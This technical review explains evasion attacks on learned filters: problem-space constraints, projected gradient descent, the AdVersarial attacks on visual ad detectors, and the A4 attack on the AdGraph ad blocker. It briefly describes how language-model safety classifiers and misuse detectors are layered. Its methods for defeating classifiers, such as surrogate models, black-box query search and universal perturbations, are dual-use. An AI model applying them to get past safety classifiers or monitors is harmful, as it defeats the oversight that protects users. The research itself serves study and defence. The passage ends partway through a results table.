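# Evading learned filters while keeping the input working: ad blockers and language-model safety classifiers compared

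## How a learned filter is evaded when the input must keep working

A learned content filter is a classifier trained on examples to block some content and let the rest through. An evasion attack alters content that the filter would block until the filter lets it pass. Most research on these attacks concerns images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly and still have a picture of the same thing. Web pages and prompts are harder to alter without breaking them. An advertiser who disguises an ad still needs it to load on a page that works, and a person who disguises a harmful question to a chatbot still needs a useful answer. An attack is functionality-preserving if the altered content still does what its maker needs it to do.

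An ad blocker stops the browser from fetching advertisements and the scripts that track visitors. Conventional ad blockers rely on filter lists, which are rules that volunteers write and maintain to recognise suspect web addresses. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) combined eight popular lists, which together had more than a hundred thousand rules. Advertisers can still evade these rules by changing domains quickly or by sending the ad through a domain that users trust. A learned ad blocker replaces the rules with a classifier. *A4* (2020), a paper on attacking such classifiers, divides them into perceptual ad blockers, which look for the visual marks of an ad, and non-perceptual ones, which use the address of a resource and the structure of the page around it. AdGraph, for example, is non-perceptual and classifies requests from a graph of the page's elements, scripts and network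 traffic.

A safety classifier screens a language model's prompts or answers for harmful content. Some developers publish their classifiers for others to run, usually with open weights, and these are called guard models. Others keep theirs inside their own service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which a first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute and reads the answer together with its prompt. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of it. Anthropic has since added another layer, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On the model Claude Fable 5, this caught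 78 percent of what a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a newer classifier on Fable 5 blocks one particular jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards) in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic already knew about that jailbreak, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

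### Feature space and problem space

A classifier bases its decision on features, a list of numbers that software computes from an object such as a web page, program or prompt. These numbers make up the feature space, and the objects themselves make up the problem space. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues gave the field's standard account of how the two spaces relate in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They write the mapping as φ(z) = x, where z is the object and x is its features.

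A toy ad blocker makes this concrete. It computes two numbers from a page. One is n, the number of nodes, meaning elements such as paragraphs, images and scripts. The other is r, the number of edges per node, where an edge links an element to the element that contains it or to the script that created it. The filter blocks an ad when

8 − 3r − 0.02n

is above 0. Take a page with 100 nodes and 150 edges. Here r is 1.5, the score is 8 − 4.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the filter blocks the ad. (Real ad blockers use features of this sort along with dozens of others.)

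Computing the numbers from a page only requires counting, but the numbers don't determine the page. Many different pages have 100 nodes and 150 edges. Other combinations match no page, such as 100 nodes with r at 1.505, which would require 150.5 edges. The mapping φ is therefore neither injective nor surjective, so it has no inverse. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attacker may know exactly which numbers would fool the filter and still not know how to build a page that has them, or whether one exists.

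Images avoid most of this problem, although their mapping from pixels to features has no inverse either. The mapping is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate the small change in the features that a small change in a pixel produces, and use this to work back from a desired change in the features to the pixels. This doesn't work for a web page, because an attacker can't add a fraction of a node. Text is somewhere in between. A neural network turns words into vectors, and calculus works on the vectors, but there is no word halfway between two words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tried changes in feature space to train a detector against disguised instructions, judged them a very crude substitute for real rewording, and used a language model to paraphrase the text instead.

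### Projected gradient descent

Attackers have good tools for working in feature space. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied as an attack on image classifiers.

The attacker begins with the features of the original object, or with a random point near them, and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient gives, for every feature, the direction in which a small change would make the answer more wrong. The attacker moves each feature a small step that way. If the result now lies outside the set of changes the attacker allows, the attacker swaps it for the nearest point inside the set. This is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and steps again, until the loss stops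 rising, and can repeat the whole run from another starting point. One round looks like this:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, α the size of the step, and Π the projection back into the allowed set. (The attack pushes the loss up. The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two collections of small images, under the simple constraint that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount.

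PGD is hard to apply to web pages because the points it should be allowed to reach are the feature vectors of pages that exist and work, and no one can write that set down as a formula. *A4* reports that standard PGD, constrained by little more than a limit on the size of the change, produced no valid result for any of 1,430 ad requests when run against AdGraph's features. It gave yes-or-no features and category labels meaningless values, and a browser cannot render a page from those.

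### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues replace the allowed set of numbers with four constraints on the object itself.

They start with the available transformations, which are the changes the attacker can make to the object automatically. A pixel's value must stay a whole number between 0 and 255. Someone disguising a program may be able to add code but not risk removing any. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that in network attacks an intruder may control only the outgoing packets, and only at the moment of sending them.

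The altered object must also keep its semantics, meaning that it must still do its job. No general procedure can determine whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count the old and new objects as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in an automated suite the attacker draws up. A typical test feeds both programs the same input and compares the outputs. This definition is practical, but only as strong as the tests. A page can pass every check for a loaded ad and still have a broken menu if no test covers the menu.

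Plausibility requires the object to look genuine to a person who inspects it. For example, source code should read as if a programmer wrote it. Plausibility is hard to test automatically, so researchers have often had to ask human judges.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, the ordinary clean-up an object may undergo before it reaches the classifier. Image compression can erase carefully placed pixels, and program analysis can delete code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues require that such processing leave the altered object unchanged. They fault an earlier attack on Android malware detectors because it added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares what the app contains and may do, and a defender could detect and remove the unused permissions.

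A valid attack must meet all four constraints. The attacker looks for a sequence of available transformations whose result passes the tests, looks genuine, survives the clean-up and scores below 0. The constraints are harder to apply to prompts than to programs and pages, because a prompt has no test suite.

### Side-effect features

Suppose the owner of the toy page decides to get the ad through by adding invisible nodes. If r stayed at 1.5, the score would be 3.5 − 0.02n. Seventy-five added nodes bring it to exactly 0, and the seventy-sixth takes it below. (Pierazzi and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the score is strictly below 0.)

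But each plain element the owner adds also lowers r, because it has to sit inside another element and so adds one edge. With k new nodes, the page has 100 + k nodes and 150 + k edges, so r falls from 1.5 towards 1 as k grows. The filter subtracts 3r, so this pushes the score back up.

| Nodes added | Edges per node in the real page | Score if r stayed at 1.5 | Score of the real page |
|---|---|---|---|
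| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 76 | 1.28 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 115 | 1.23 | −0.80 | 0.002 |
| 116 | 1.23 | −0.82 | −0.01 |

The owner needs 116 nodes, about 50% more than calculated in feature space. The gap is wider at the start, when the first new node lowers the score by about 0.005, a quarter of the expected 0.02.

The fall in r is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature, one that changes only because the altered object must remain valid. They write these features as a vector η. The attacker aims for x + δ, the original features plus a chosen change, but gets x + δ + η. In the Android apps they study, an attacker who wants to add a call typical of harmless software must also add valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on, and each of these may register as a feature too. *A4* reports the same effect on real pages, where adding nodes also shifted the average connectivity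 of the page's graph.

Side effects follow no gradient, so they can help evasion as well as hurt it. If the owner creates the new elements with a script, each element adds two edges, one to the element around it and one to the script. This raises r, and 51 nodes are then enough. Anyone can work this out beforehand in the toy example, but an attacker usually can't for a real page or program, because the same addition may have different side effects in different pages or programs.

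One remedy is to overshoot in feature space. An attacker who had aimed for a score of −0.82 there, instead of the first value below 0, would have added 116 nodes from the outset and succeeded. Overshooting requires extra nodes, and it has a limit. Pierazzi and colleagues show that if the attacker has already pushed the score as low as the feature-space rules allow, the real object can at best match that score.

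### Two theorems about when a real attack exists

Calculations in feature space are still worth making, and Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about what they are worth.

First, a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists. A successful real attack consists of transformations that each change the features, and these changes add up to a total change. Because the rules for feature space derive from the rules for real objects, they are never stricter, so the same total change is allowed in feature space and evades the filter there too. If no feature-space attack exists, the attacker can stop looking for a real one.

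An attack that works in feature space may be impossible on the real page. Suppose the page becomes too slow for visitors with more than 100 extra nodes, and the owner can add only plain elements. The attack needs 76 nodes in feature space, which is within the limit, but 116 on the real page, so it can't be carried out.

The second theorem gives a condition that would close the gap. If a feature-space attack exists, and the attacker knows valid transformations that can set any feature to any permitted value without changing the others, then a real attack is certain to exist. The attacker sets each feature in turn to its calculated value. The toy example comes close to meeting this condition once the owner can use both kinds of element. Using 38 plain elements and 38 made by script adds 76 nodes and 114 edges, which keeps r at exactly 1.5, so 76 nodes are in fact enough.

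Few attackers outside the image domain have such control, but the second theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary. The owner with plain elements and no limit on their number does not meet it but still evades the filter with 116 of them. Neither theorem settles the many cases that fall between them, so the attacker has to search. *Phantomware* (2026), which concerns malware, warns that even an unlimited search may fail, because a program's working variants form a discrete and tightly constrained set that may contain none the detector misses.

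### How much the constraints cost in practice

Pierazzi and colleagues disguised Android malware by adding working code cut from harmless apps. They first measured all the features each piece would add, including side effects, then inserted the useful pieces behind conditions that are never true, so that the new code does not run. On a collection of about 170,000 apps, every malicious app they managed to rebuild evaded the detector, and most took less than 100 seconds. This result excludes the apps on which their transplanting software crashed, between a tenth and a quarter of the total depending on the setting, which they attributed to bugs. According to *REPLICANT* (2026), using collections of code measured in advance has since become the usual way to disguise Android malware, and the remaining problem is choosing which pieces to use.

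So constraints do not necessarily make an attack fail. *PAD* (2023), also on Android malware, reports from preliminary experiments that side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks in the feature space it used. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* takes the more common view that success rates in feature space systematically overstate what attackers can achieve with real objects. Both can be right, because how much a side effect matters depends on what the classifier measures and how much room the attacker has to compensate. An Android app has plenty of room for code that never runs.

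Feature-space tests can also make a detector look safer than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two detectors, one of them hardened so that an attacker would have to change many more features. The hardened detector was much safer by the usual measure, the size of the change in feature space. But in real apps the extra features were easy to add, since one transplanted piece can bring in many at once, and the attack evaded the hardened detector as completely as the ordinary one.

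Many published attacks are never tested to see whether the altered input still works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that even the attacks that altered real network packets lacked a check on whether the intrusion still worked. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) makes progress by changing only features that an attacker could control, but states that it does not ensure that packet counts are whole numbers, that dependencies between features hold, or that the attack still works.

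The time needed to generate realistic attacks explains some of this. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that realistic attacks were slower than unrealistic ones by factors ranging from 3.8 for text to 22,650 for malware. They then tested whether training on unrealistic examples protected models against realistic attacks. It worked well for detectors of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) and helped somewhat for text. It hardly helped for malware, because the unrealistic malware examples moved the features in different directions from the realistic ones. A result from feature space may carry over to the real world, but someone has to check it for each kind of object.

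### What the attacker knows about the filter

To use PGD, an attacker needs access to the classifier to compute its gradient. Researchers sort attackers' knowledge into three levels, separately from what attackers may change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For instance, *A4* assumes the attacker knows the features and the training data but not the model, since anyone can crawl the public web and collect similar data.

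A white-box attacker of the toy filter has the formula and can calculate by hand that 116 nodes must be added. A grey-box attacker who knows only that the filter uses n and r would train a surrogate model, a copy fitted to data or to the filter's outputs, and compute the attack on that. This often works because changes that evade one model tend to evade others trained for the same task, but small errors in the copy can make the attack fail. If the surrogate's formula had 7.9 where the real filter has 8, the attacker would add only 110 nodes and the filter would still block the ad.

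How easily a black-box attacker can evade a filter depends heavily on whether the system returns a score or only a verdict. If the toy filter returned a score, the attacker would learn after adding one node that the score was changing at a quarter of the expected rate. An attacker who saw only the verdict would learn nothing from the first 115 nodes except that the ad was still blocked, but could find the number needed in 14 queries by doubling the number of nodes each time and then narrowing the range. Real classifiers have far more features, and their scores don't change so steadily, but according to NIST, the best recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

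Some attackers try to evade filters without using optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that collect passwords. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. In these attempts, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images.

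## Seven visual ad detectors and the 2019 attacks on them

Facebook announced in August 2016 that it would disguise the technical signs that marked its ads so that the ads would get past ad blockers (Meyer, 2016). Two days later, *Facebook Goes to War With Ad Blockers* (Meyer, 2016) reported that volunteers had already updated EasyList, the filter list behind Adblock Plus and other blockers, to counter the change.

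Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, thought ad blockers could escape this cycle. Filter lists use information that visitors never see, such as web addresses and the code that describes a page's elements. Publishers can change this information freely, but US and EU rules require ads to be recognisable to people. Many ads carry a "Sponsored" caption or the AdChoices logo, an industry mark for ads based on a visitor's past browsing. Storey and colleagues proposed a perceptual ad blocker that would look for these marks as a person would. They argued that defeating it would require the industry to approve a new way of labelling ads. They also expected it to find every ad that followed a known and unambiguous labelling standard. It would have to download an ad before classifying it, so it could not stop trackers.

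In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues tested this idea on seven visual ad detectors and evaded all of them. They presented the results at a security conference in 2019.

### Different markup, same picture

The first perceptual blocker, Ad-Highlighter, by Storey and colleagues, still depended on markup. It collected the image elements on a page and compared the file behind each one with known versions of the AdChoices logo. This works only if the browser displays the file as it is. To reduce the number of downloads, many sites store several images in one file and use style rules to show the part they need. Tramèr and colleagues found two AdChoices logos on CNN's site that were stored this way, and Ad-Highlighter missed both. A publisher could also evade it by cutting the logo into separate files and placing them side by side, so that visitors would see an ordinary logo even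 though no single file contained one.

The same trick works on text. uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, searched Facebook posts for the word "Sponsored", and Facebook kept changing the markup that produced it. Drecksler (2026), in *uBlock Origin stops maintaining its Facebook ad filters, so ads will return*, relays users' accounts that Facebook puts each letter in its own piece of markup, shuffles the pieces and adds fake characters. Visitors still see the usual caption. Many versions of the markup produce the same picture, so Facebook can keep changing it without affecting the ad.

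A publisher can also overload a blocker that checks elements one by one, using a script that adds thousands of dummy images to the page. The blocker must then either classify them all, which slows the page down, or stop checking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a blocker could avoid the fight over markup only by classifying rendered content, meaning the picture the browser draws.

### Element-based, frame-based and page-based detectors

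The seven detectors follow three designs. An element-based detector examines single elements, such as image files. A frame-based detector examines the rendered content of an iframe, a separate page embedded in the main one. Many ads load in iframes. A page-based detector takes a screenshot of the whole page and draws a box around each ad.

Adblock Plus was developing a page-based detector called Sentinel but had not released it, so Tramèr and colleagues trained their own on about 2,900 screenshots of news sites. They used the same network as Sentinel, YOLOv3, which locates objects in pictures. One author built the detector and another designed the attacks, without communicating, to avoid attacking a conveniently weak model. The group also attacked Percival, a small neural network that Din, Tigas and colleagues built to run inside the browser (*PERCIVAL*, 2019). Percival checks each image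 after the browser decodes it and before the visitor sees it.

The table shows how often each detector erred on unaltered material from ten popular news sites, and how often the attacks evaded it. Percival's error counts are the ones Din and colleagues quote.

| Detector | What it searches for | Missed | False alarms | Limit on the attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing (element) | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | 3 transparent rows and columns | 100% |
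| SIFT (element) | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | Total change of 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition (element) | AdChoices logo with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | Total change of 2.0 | 100% |
| YOLOv3 (frame) | AdChoices logo in an ad | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | 4/255 per pixel | 100% |
| ResNet (frame) | Ads | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | 2/255 per pixel | 100% |
| Percival (single images) | Ads | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | Barely visible changes | 100% |
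| YOLOv3 (page) | Ads | 6 of 30 | 2 | Three attacks, described below | 95–100% |

A limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change each of a pixel's colour values by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The "total change" is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

### Attacks on logos and single ads

Average hashing shrinks an image to 25 by 25 pixels and records a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. Two images match if fewer than 125 of these 625 digits differ. Slight colour changes hardly affect the result, because only pixels close to the average can switch, but moving the logo slightly changes many of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues added up to three transparent rows and columns to each logo, which shifted the pattern enough to prevent a match while leaving the logo's appearance unchanged when laid over an ad.

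SIFT picks out distinctive points, such as corners and edges, and counts how many match the logo's. The attackers could not compute its gradient directly, so they estimated it by trying many small changes. They reduced the share of matching points to below 5%, while the detector required 20%.

The attackers could use projected gradient descent almost unchanged against the neural networks. A blocker that judges pixels avoids markup tricks, but an attacker can change pixels in tiny steps. Changes of up to 2/255 hid all 39 ads from ResNet, a standard image classifier that other researchers had trained to recognise ads. ResNet had missed 21 of them without the attack, so the attack had only 18 to hide. For the detector that searches ads for the AdChoices logo, the attackers left the logo untouched and changed the rest of the ad by up to 4/255.

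This undermines the prediction that evasion would require a new labelling standard. Tramèr and colleagues argued that even altering the logo was compatible with the law's purpose, since people could still recognise it. The industry does restrict changes to the logo, but the 41 logos they collected included 19 clearly different variants. A regulator might still object to a logo altered specifically to defeat ad blockers.

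### One mask for every page

A page-based detector is harder to attack because several parties supply parts of the screenshot. The publisher controls the page but usually can't read or predict the ads that load in iframes, and the ad network doesn't control the articles around its ads. Either one therefore needs a change that evades the detector whatever the other supplies.

Tramèr and colleagues solved this by computing a universal perturbation, a single change that evades the detector on many different inputs. They applied the same change to every screenshot in a collection, added up the detector's losses and adjusted the change to reduce the sum. They then tested it on screenshots they had not used in the calculation.

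YOLOv3 considers 10,647 possible boxes in each screenshot, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and keeps those above a threshold, typically 0.5. To hide the ads, the attacker minimises

L = Σ max(confidence − κ, 0)

where the sum runs over all the boxes and κ is no higher than the threshold. Boxes below κ contribute nothing. Once L reaches 0, no box is left above the threshold and the detector reports no ads.

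The publisher can't edit the inside of an ad's iframe, but can lay a nearly transparent image over the whole page, ads included. With a mask at 1% opacity, each displayed pixel is

0.99 × page + 0.01 × mask

A white pixel (255) under a black mask pixel (0) becomes about 252. No colour value can change by more than 2.55, so the limit is about as strict as in the attacks on single ads.

The attackers tiled a 20 KB mask across the page, because a mask for a full 1920 by 1080 screen would take up more than a megabyte and fit only that resolution. Style rules kept the mask on top of the page and let clicks pass through. They computed it on 200 screenshots and tested it on 20 others that shared no sites or ads with the first set. It hid every ad from the detector, so any publisher could have used the same file. It also kept working in Chrome when they scrolled or resized the window.

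An ad blocker could find and remove such overlays before taking its screenshot, though publishers would then look for other ways to write them. Tramèr and colleagues also designed attacks that need no overlay for a single site, the BBC's, where most articles had an ad banner in the same place. They used 180 screenshots to compute each change and 20 to test it. Acting as the publisher, they altered only a 20-pixel-high strip of white background below the banner, by up to 3/255. This hid the ad from the detector in all 20 test screenshots.

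The ad network had more trouble, because the researchers could not find one change that would hide its ads on every site. The detector relied much more on an ad's position in the layout than on its content. For the BBC alone, they found a mask of up to 4/255 that the network could add to any banner, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 cases. Their results table reports this as 95%, so the 100% success rate in their abstract does not hold for this attack. The difference is one screenshot, and 20 screenshots are too few to establish a rate precisely. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 86%.

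### Attacks that cause false alarms

Some publishers try to trick ad blockers into hiding a fake ad, called a honeypot. A script checks whether the honeypot disappears, and if it does, the publisher can ask the visitor to turn off their ad blocker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites used this method.

A honeypot for a visual detector can look like empty background. The researchers made a footer that could be used on any site and set off a false alarm on 19 of 20 test pages. It needed pixel changes of up to 32/255, perhaps because ads seldom appear at the bottom of a page. For the BBC, a strip 50 pixels high in the page header worked on all 20 test pages with changes of up to 4/255. They also made a page-wide mask that made the detector draw boxes that were far too large. A blocker that acted on these boxes would break the page, so it might have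 to switch itself off.

False alarms can also harm other users. In one attack, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture, and the ad blocker removes a harmless post by another user, Tom. Browsers normally prevent one party's content from interfering with another's, but an ad blocker has permission to edit the whole page. YOLOv3 uses the full screenshot to place every box, so Jerry's picture can produce a box around Tom's post, which would hide the post from everyone who uses the blocker. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a mock Facebook screenshot with their own detector.

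Din and colleagues deny that Percival has this weakness. They say that the demonstration against it used two supposedly harmless images, but one was not harmless and the other was blank. When they substituted ordinary stock images, Percival displayed both. Their account fits Percival's design, since it judges each image separately. Tramèr and colleagues' own classification of attacks also lists this one only against page-based detectors. However, Percival did block honeypots.

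When Ad-Highlighter found a "Sponsored" link on Facebook, it clicked the link to check whether it led to a page about advertising. A malicious user could exploit this to make other people's browsers send requests to any address.

### Whether ad blocking is the worst case for a visual classifier

Tramèr and colleagues argued that ad blockers face "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". The detector runs in the user's browser, so attackers can download it and prepare their changes in advance with full knowledge of the model. The blocker has to respond almost immediately on an ordinary computer, while avoiding both missed ads and false alarms. Even if it could detect an altered image, it couldn't determine whether the image was a disguised ad or a honeypot.

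They compared this with software that solves CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Such software handles far larger distortions, but its owner can keep it private, run it on powerful hardware and take two or three minutes to solve a puzzle. The puzzle's designer also has no obvious reason to trigger false alarms.

Din and colleagues replied that defenders could update a small model frequently. They trained a new network in nine minutes, without new data, and it correctly classified every altered image that Tramèr and colleagues had made for Percival. But those images targeted the old network, and Din and colleagues did not test images made for the new one, which an attacker could also download. They accepted that some images might fool several models but argued that frequent updates would still make evasion harder. Whether updates help depends on how quickly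 attackers can compute and distribute new changes, and a 20 KB mask is easy to distribute.

Their other defence was to read each image before the browser combines it with the rest of the page, so a transparent mask on top has no effect. This stops the page-wide attack, but what the detector examines can again differ from what the visitor sees. Percival skips images smaller than 100 by 100 pixels to save time, so it would not check an ad made of smaller tiles. It also ignores pictures that a script draws pixel by pixel.

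The argument is stronger on what attackers know and how long they have to prepare than on what they control. The ad network could not find a change that worked across sites, and publishers must keep their pages pleasant to use. They also don't know in advance which blocker, if any, a visitor has. Tramèr and colleagues said that attackers could evade several models at once, but each attack in their paper targeted only one.

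Visual detectors of that period also made many mistakes when nobody was attacking them. Din and colleagues used Percival on Facebook for 35 days and counted 354 ads and 1,830 other items. Percival missed 106 of the ads and wrongly blocked 68 of the other items. Its accuracy was 92%, but a blocker that let everything through would have scored 84%.

Facebook and ad blockers continued their older contest over markup. AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the developers of uBlock Origin stopped trying to block Facebook's ads, because Facebook changed them whenever a large ad blocker began to recognise them. Facebook can alter the ads freely because it serves them from its own servers. Drecksler says the existing filters remain, but the team will no longer repair them.

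## The A4 attack on the AdGraph ad blocker

The visual detectors failed because an attacker can change pixels in steps too small for people to notice. AdGraph, the ad blocker that Iqbal and colleagues built, instead classifies each request by its web address and by how the page came to make it. An attacker can't change either of these in such small steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021) nevertheless describe an attack, A4, in *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples* that got past AdGraph with 81% of the ad requests they tried. An early version, described in *A4* in 2020, changed seven features and succeeded 60% of the time.

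### How AdGraph classifies a request

AdGraph is a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. While a page loads, AdGraph records the process as a graph with four kinds of node. HTML nodes represent page elements such as paragraphs and images, script nodes represent pieces of JavaScript, and network nodes represent the files the page requests. A single parser node represents the part of the browser that reads the page's code. Edges link an element to its neighbours and the elements inside it, a script to the elements it creates or changes, and an element or script to the files it requests.

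When a script inserts an image into a page, the graph has an edge from the script to the image element and another from that element to the image file. A filter list has rules only for the file's address. AdGraph can also use the fact that a script created the image, where that script came from, and which elements surround the image.

For each request, AdGraph computes 64 features according to Iqbal and colleagues, or 65 according to Zhu and colleagues. Content features describe the request, such as the length of its address, whether the address contains a word like "banner", and whether it leads to a different domain from the page's. Structural features describe the graph, such as its total number of nodes or the number of connections an element has. Iqbal and colleagues found that more than 90% of ads came from other domains and that ads had longer addresses on average.

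A random forest then classifies the request. It has 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the address is longer than 90 characters, and then votes "ad" or "not an ad". If most trees vote "ad", the browser doesn't send the request.

On 540,341 requests from popular sites, AdGraph agreed with the filter lists 95.33% of the time. The lists labelled 19% of these requests as ads, so a blocker that let everything through would have agreed with them 81% of the time. AdGraph caught 86.6% of the requests the lists labelled as ads. It needs a modified browser, which makes it hard to distribute. When Iqbal and colleagues rebuilt it as an ordinary browser extension, it caught noticeably fewer ads.

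AdGraph's designers expected the structural features to be harder to manipulate than the content features. An advertiser can edit an address without changing anything else, but the designers argued that changing an element's place in the graph would require changing its neighbours and then the neighbours of those.

### A surrogate with a gradient

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient, and a random forest has none that an attacker could use. Lengthening an address from 80 to 81 characters usually changes no votes, but if it crosses a threshold in one of the trees, that tree's vote may flip at once. Until a vote flips, the attacker can't tell from the forest's output whether they are getting closer.

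Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model, a neural network with three hidden layers, and computed gradients on that. They assumed a grey-box attacker who has AdGraph's training data and can see how it classifies any request. The surrogate was trained on the same requests as the forest, with the forest's classifications as labels, so it also learned the forest's mistakes, which is what an attacker wants. It matched the forest's classifications on 90% of test requests. Whenever the two models classified an ad differently during the attack, Zhu and colleagues trained the surrogate further on that ad, up to ten times.

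Iqbal and colleagues had published AdGraph's code but not its trained model, so Zhu and colleagues trained a new random forest to attack. They used 453,526 requests from a December 2020 crawl of the 10,000 most popular websites, and the forest reached 93% accuracy.

### What the attack may change

Of the 65 features, A4 changes 19 that were chosen because a publisher can control them. Eight concern the address of the request, such as its length and whether it contains advertising words, semicolons or the dimensions of an ad. The other eleven concern the page, including the numbers of nodes and edges, the connections and siblings of the element that makes the request, and advertising words in the elements around it. A4 does not change the server's name in the address, so the request still reaches the advertiser.

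Each change must leave yes-or-no features at exactly 0 or 1. It can increase counts but not reduce them, because Zhu and colleagues assumed that adding something to a page should not break it, while removing something might.

The second rule forbids shortening addresses, even though long addresses are typical of ads and an advertiser would presumably want shorter ones. The 2020 version of the attack lengthened addresses instead, by 21,165 characters on average, and used this change more often than any other. *A4* explains that what holds for ads on average need not hold for every combination of features, and that the attack looks for places where the classifier's boundary differs from the real pattern. Ordinary addresses are rarely that long, so the forest probably had few such examples to learn from.

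Zhu and colleagues also had to adapt PGD's limit on the size of a change. PGD usually scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, then applies the same limit to all of them. With a limit of 0.3, a yes-or-no feature could never get past the halfway point and flip. A4 therefore limits only the numerical features. Each can change by at most 30% of its range across all the data or 50% of its value on the page, whichever is smaller. In the data for the 2020 version, the range of node counts was about 95,000, so the first limit alone would let an attacker add 28,000 nodes to a page that had 1,000. The second limit reduces this to 500.

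When A4 changed only structural features, successful attacks still increased the number of page elements by 55% on average. This may be because the ceiling applies to all nodes in the graph, including scripts and requests, while this figure counts only page elements. The median increase was 14%, so a small number of pages account for much of the growth.

### One round of the search

The attack proceeds in rounds:

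1. The attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate and moves the features 15 small steps, each of size 0.07. A yes-or-no feature needs eight such steps to get from 0 to above 0.5, so applying the rules after every step would keep resetting it.
2. The attacker applies the rules, which means rounding the yes-or-no features, undoing any fall in a count and cutting changes that exceed the limit.
3. The attacker writes the result into the page. This involves adding invisible elements, replacing suspicious words in the address with other text, and padding the address with characters that have no function.
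4. The attacker renders the page and extracts all its features again, including those the attack did not mean to change.
5. The attacker asks the real forest for its verdict. If the forest still says "ad", the next round starts from the features extracted in step 4. The attack gives up after 20 rounds.

Plain PGD lacks steps 4 and 5. With A4, the owner of the toy page would add the 76 nodes calculated in feature space, measure the page again, find that the filter still blocked the ad, and continue the attack from the new measurements.

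The loop depends on the attacker being able to query the forest in every round, which is realistic for ad blockers. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdVersa* that a blocker running on the user's own device protects the user's privacy but also gives attackers unlimited queries.

### Where the new elements go

A4 uses two strategies to place new nodes on the page. The centralized strategy puts them all inside one existing element, and the distributed strategy spreads them over many. Both raise the node count equally, but their side effects differ.

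The difference shows up in a feature called average degree of connectivity. To calculate it, AdGraph divides by the number of connections of the best-connected node on the page. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the number it divides is the average number of connections per node. The toy page has 100 nodes and 150 edges, so the average is 3. If its best-connected node has 10 connections, the feature is 0.30. Now the owner adds 50 plain elements, which lowers the average to 2.67:

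| Placement of 50 new elements | Most connections of any node | Connectivity feature |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 10 | 0.30 |
| Distributed over 50 less connected elements | 10 | 0.27 |
| Centralized in the best-connected element | 60 | 0.04 |

The distributed strategy hardly changes the feature, while the centralized one reduces it to almost nothing. Of the 19 features, this one was the most useful to the forest for identifying ad requests, so the side effect can determine whether the attack works.

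A4 tries both strategies and keeps whichever evades the forest. Both contributed in 67% of its successes, while only the distributed strategy worked in 19% and only the centralized one in 14%. When the attack changed structural features alone, more than half of the successes depended on one particular strategy. Zhu and colleagues tested no other strategies, so better placements may exist.

### Results on 2,000 ad requests

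Zhu and colleagues tested A4 on 2,000 ad requests and compared it with three simpler attacks. The first was PGD without the rules. The second and third followed the rules but stopped after one round, and the third used random changes instead of a gradient. The table shows the share of requests that evaded the forest under each attack.

| Attack | All 19 features | Address only | Structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
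| PGD without the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes, one round | 32.67% | 18.98% | 32.65% |
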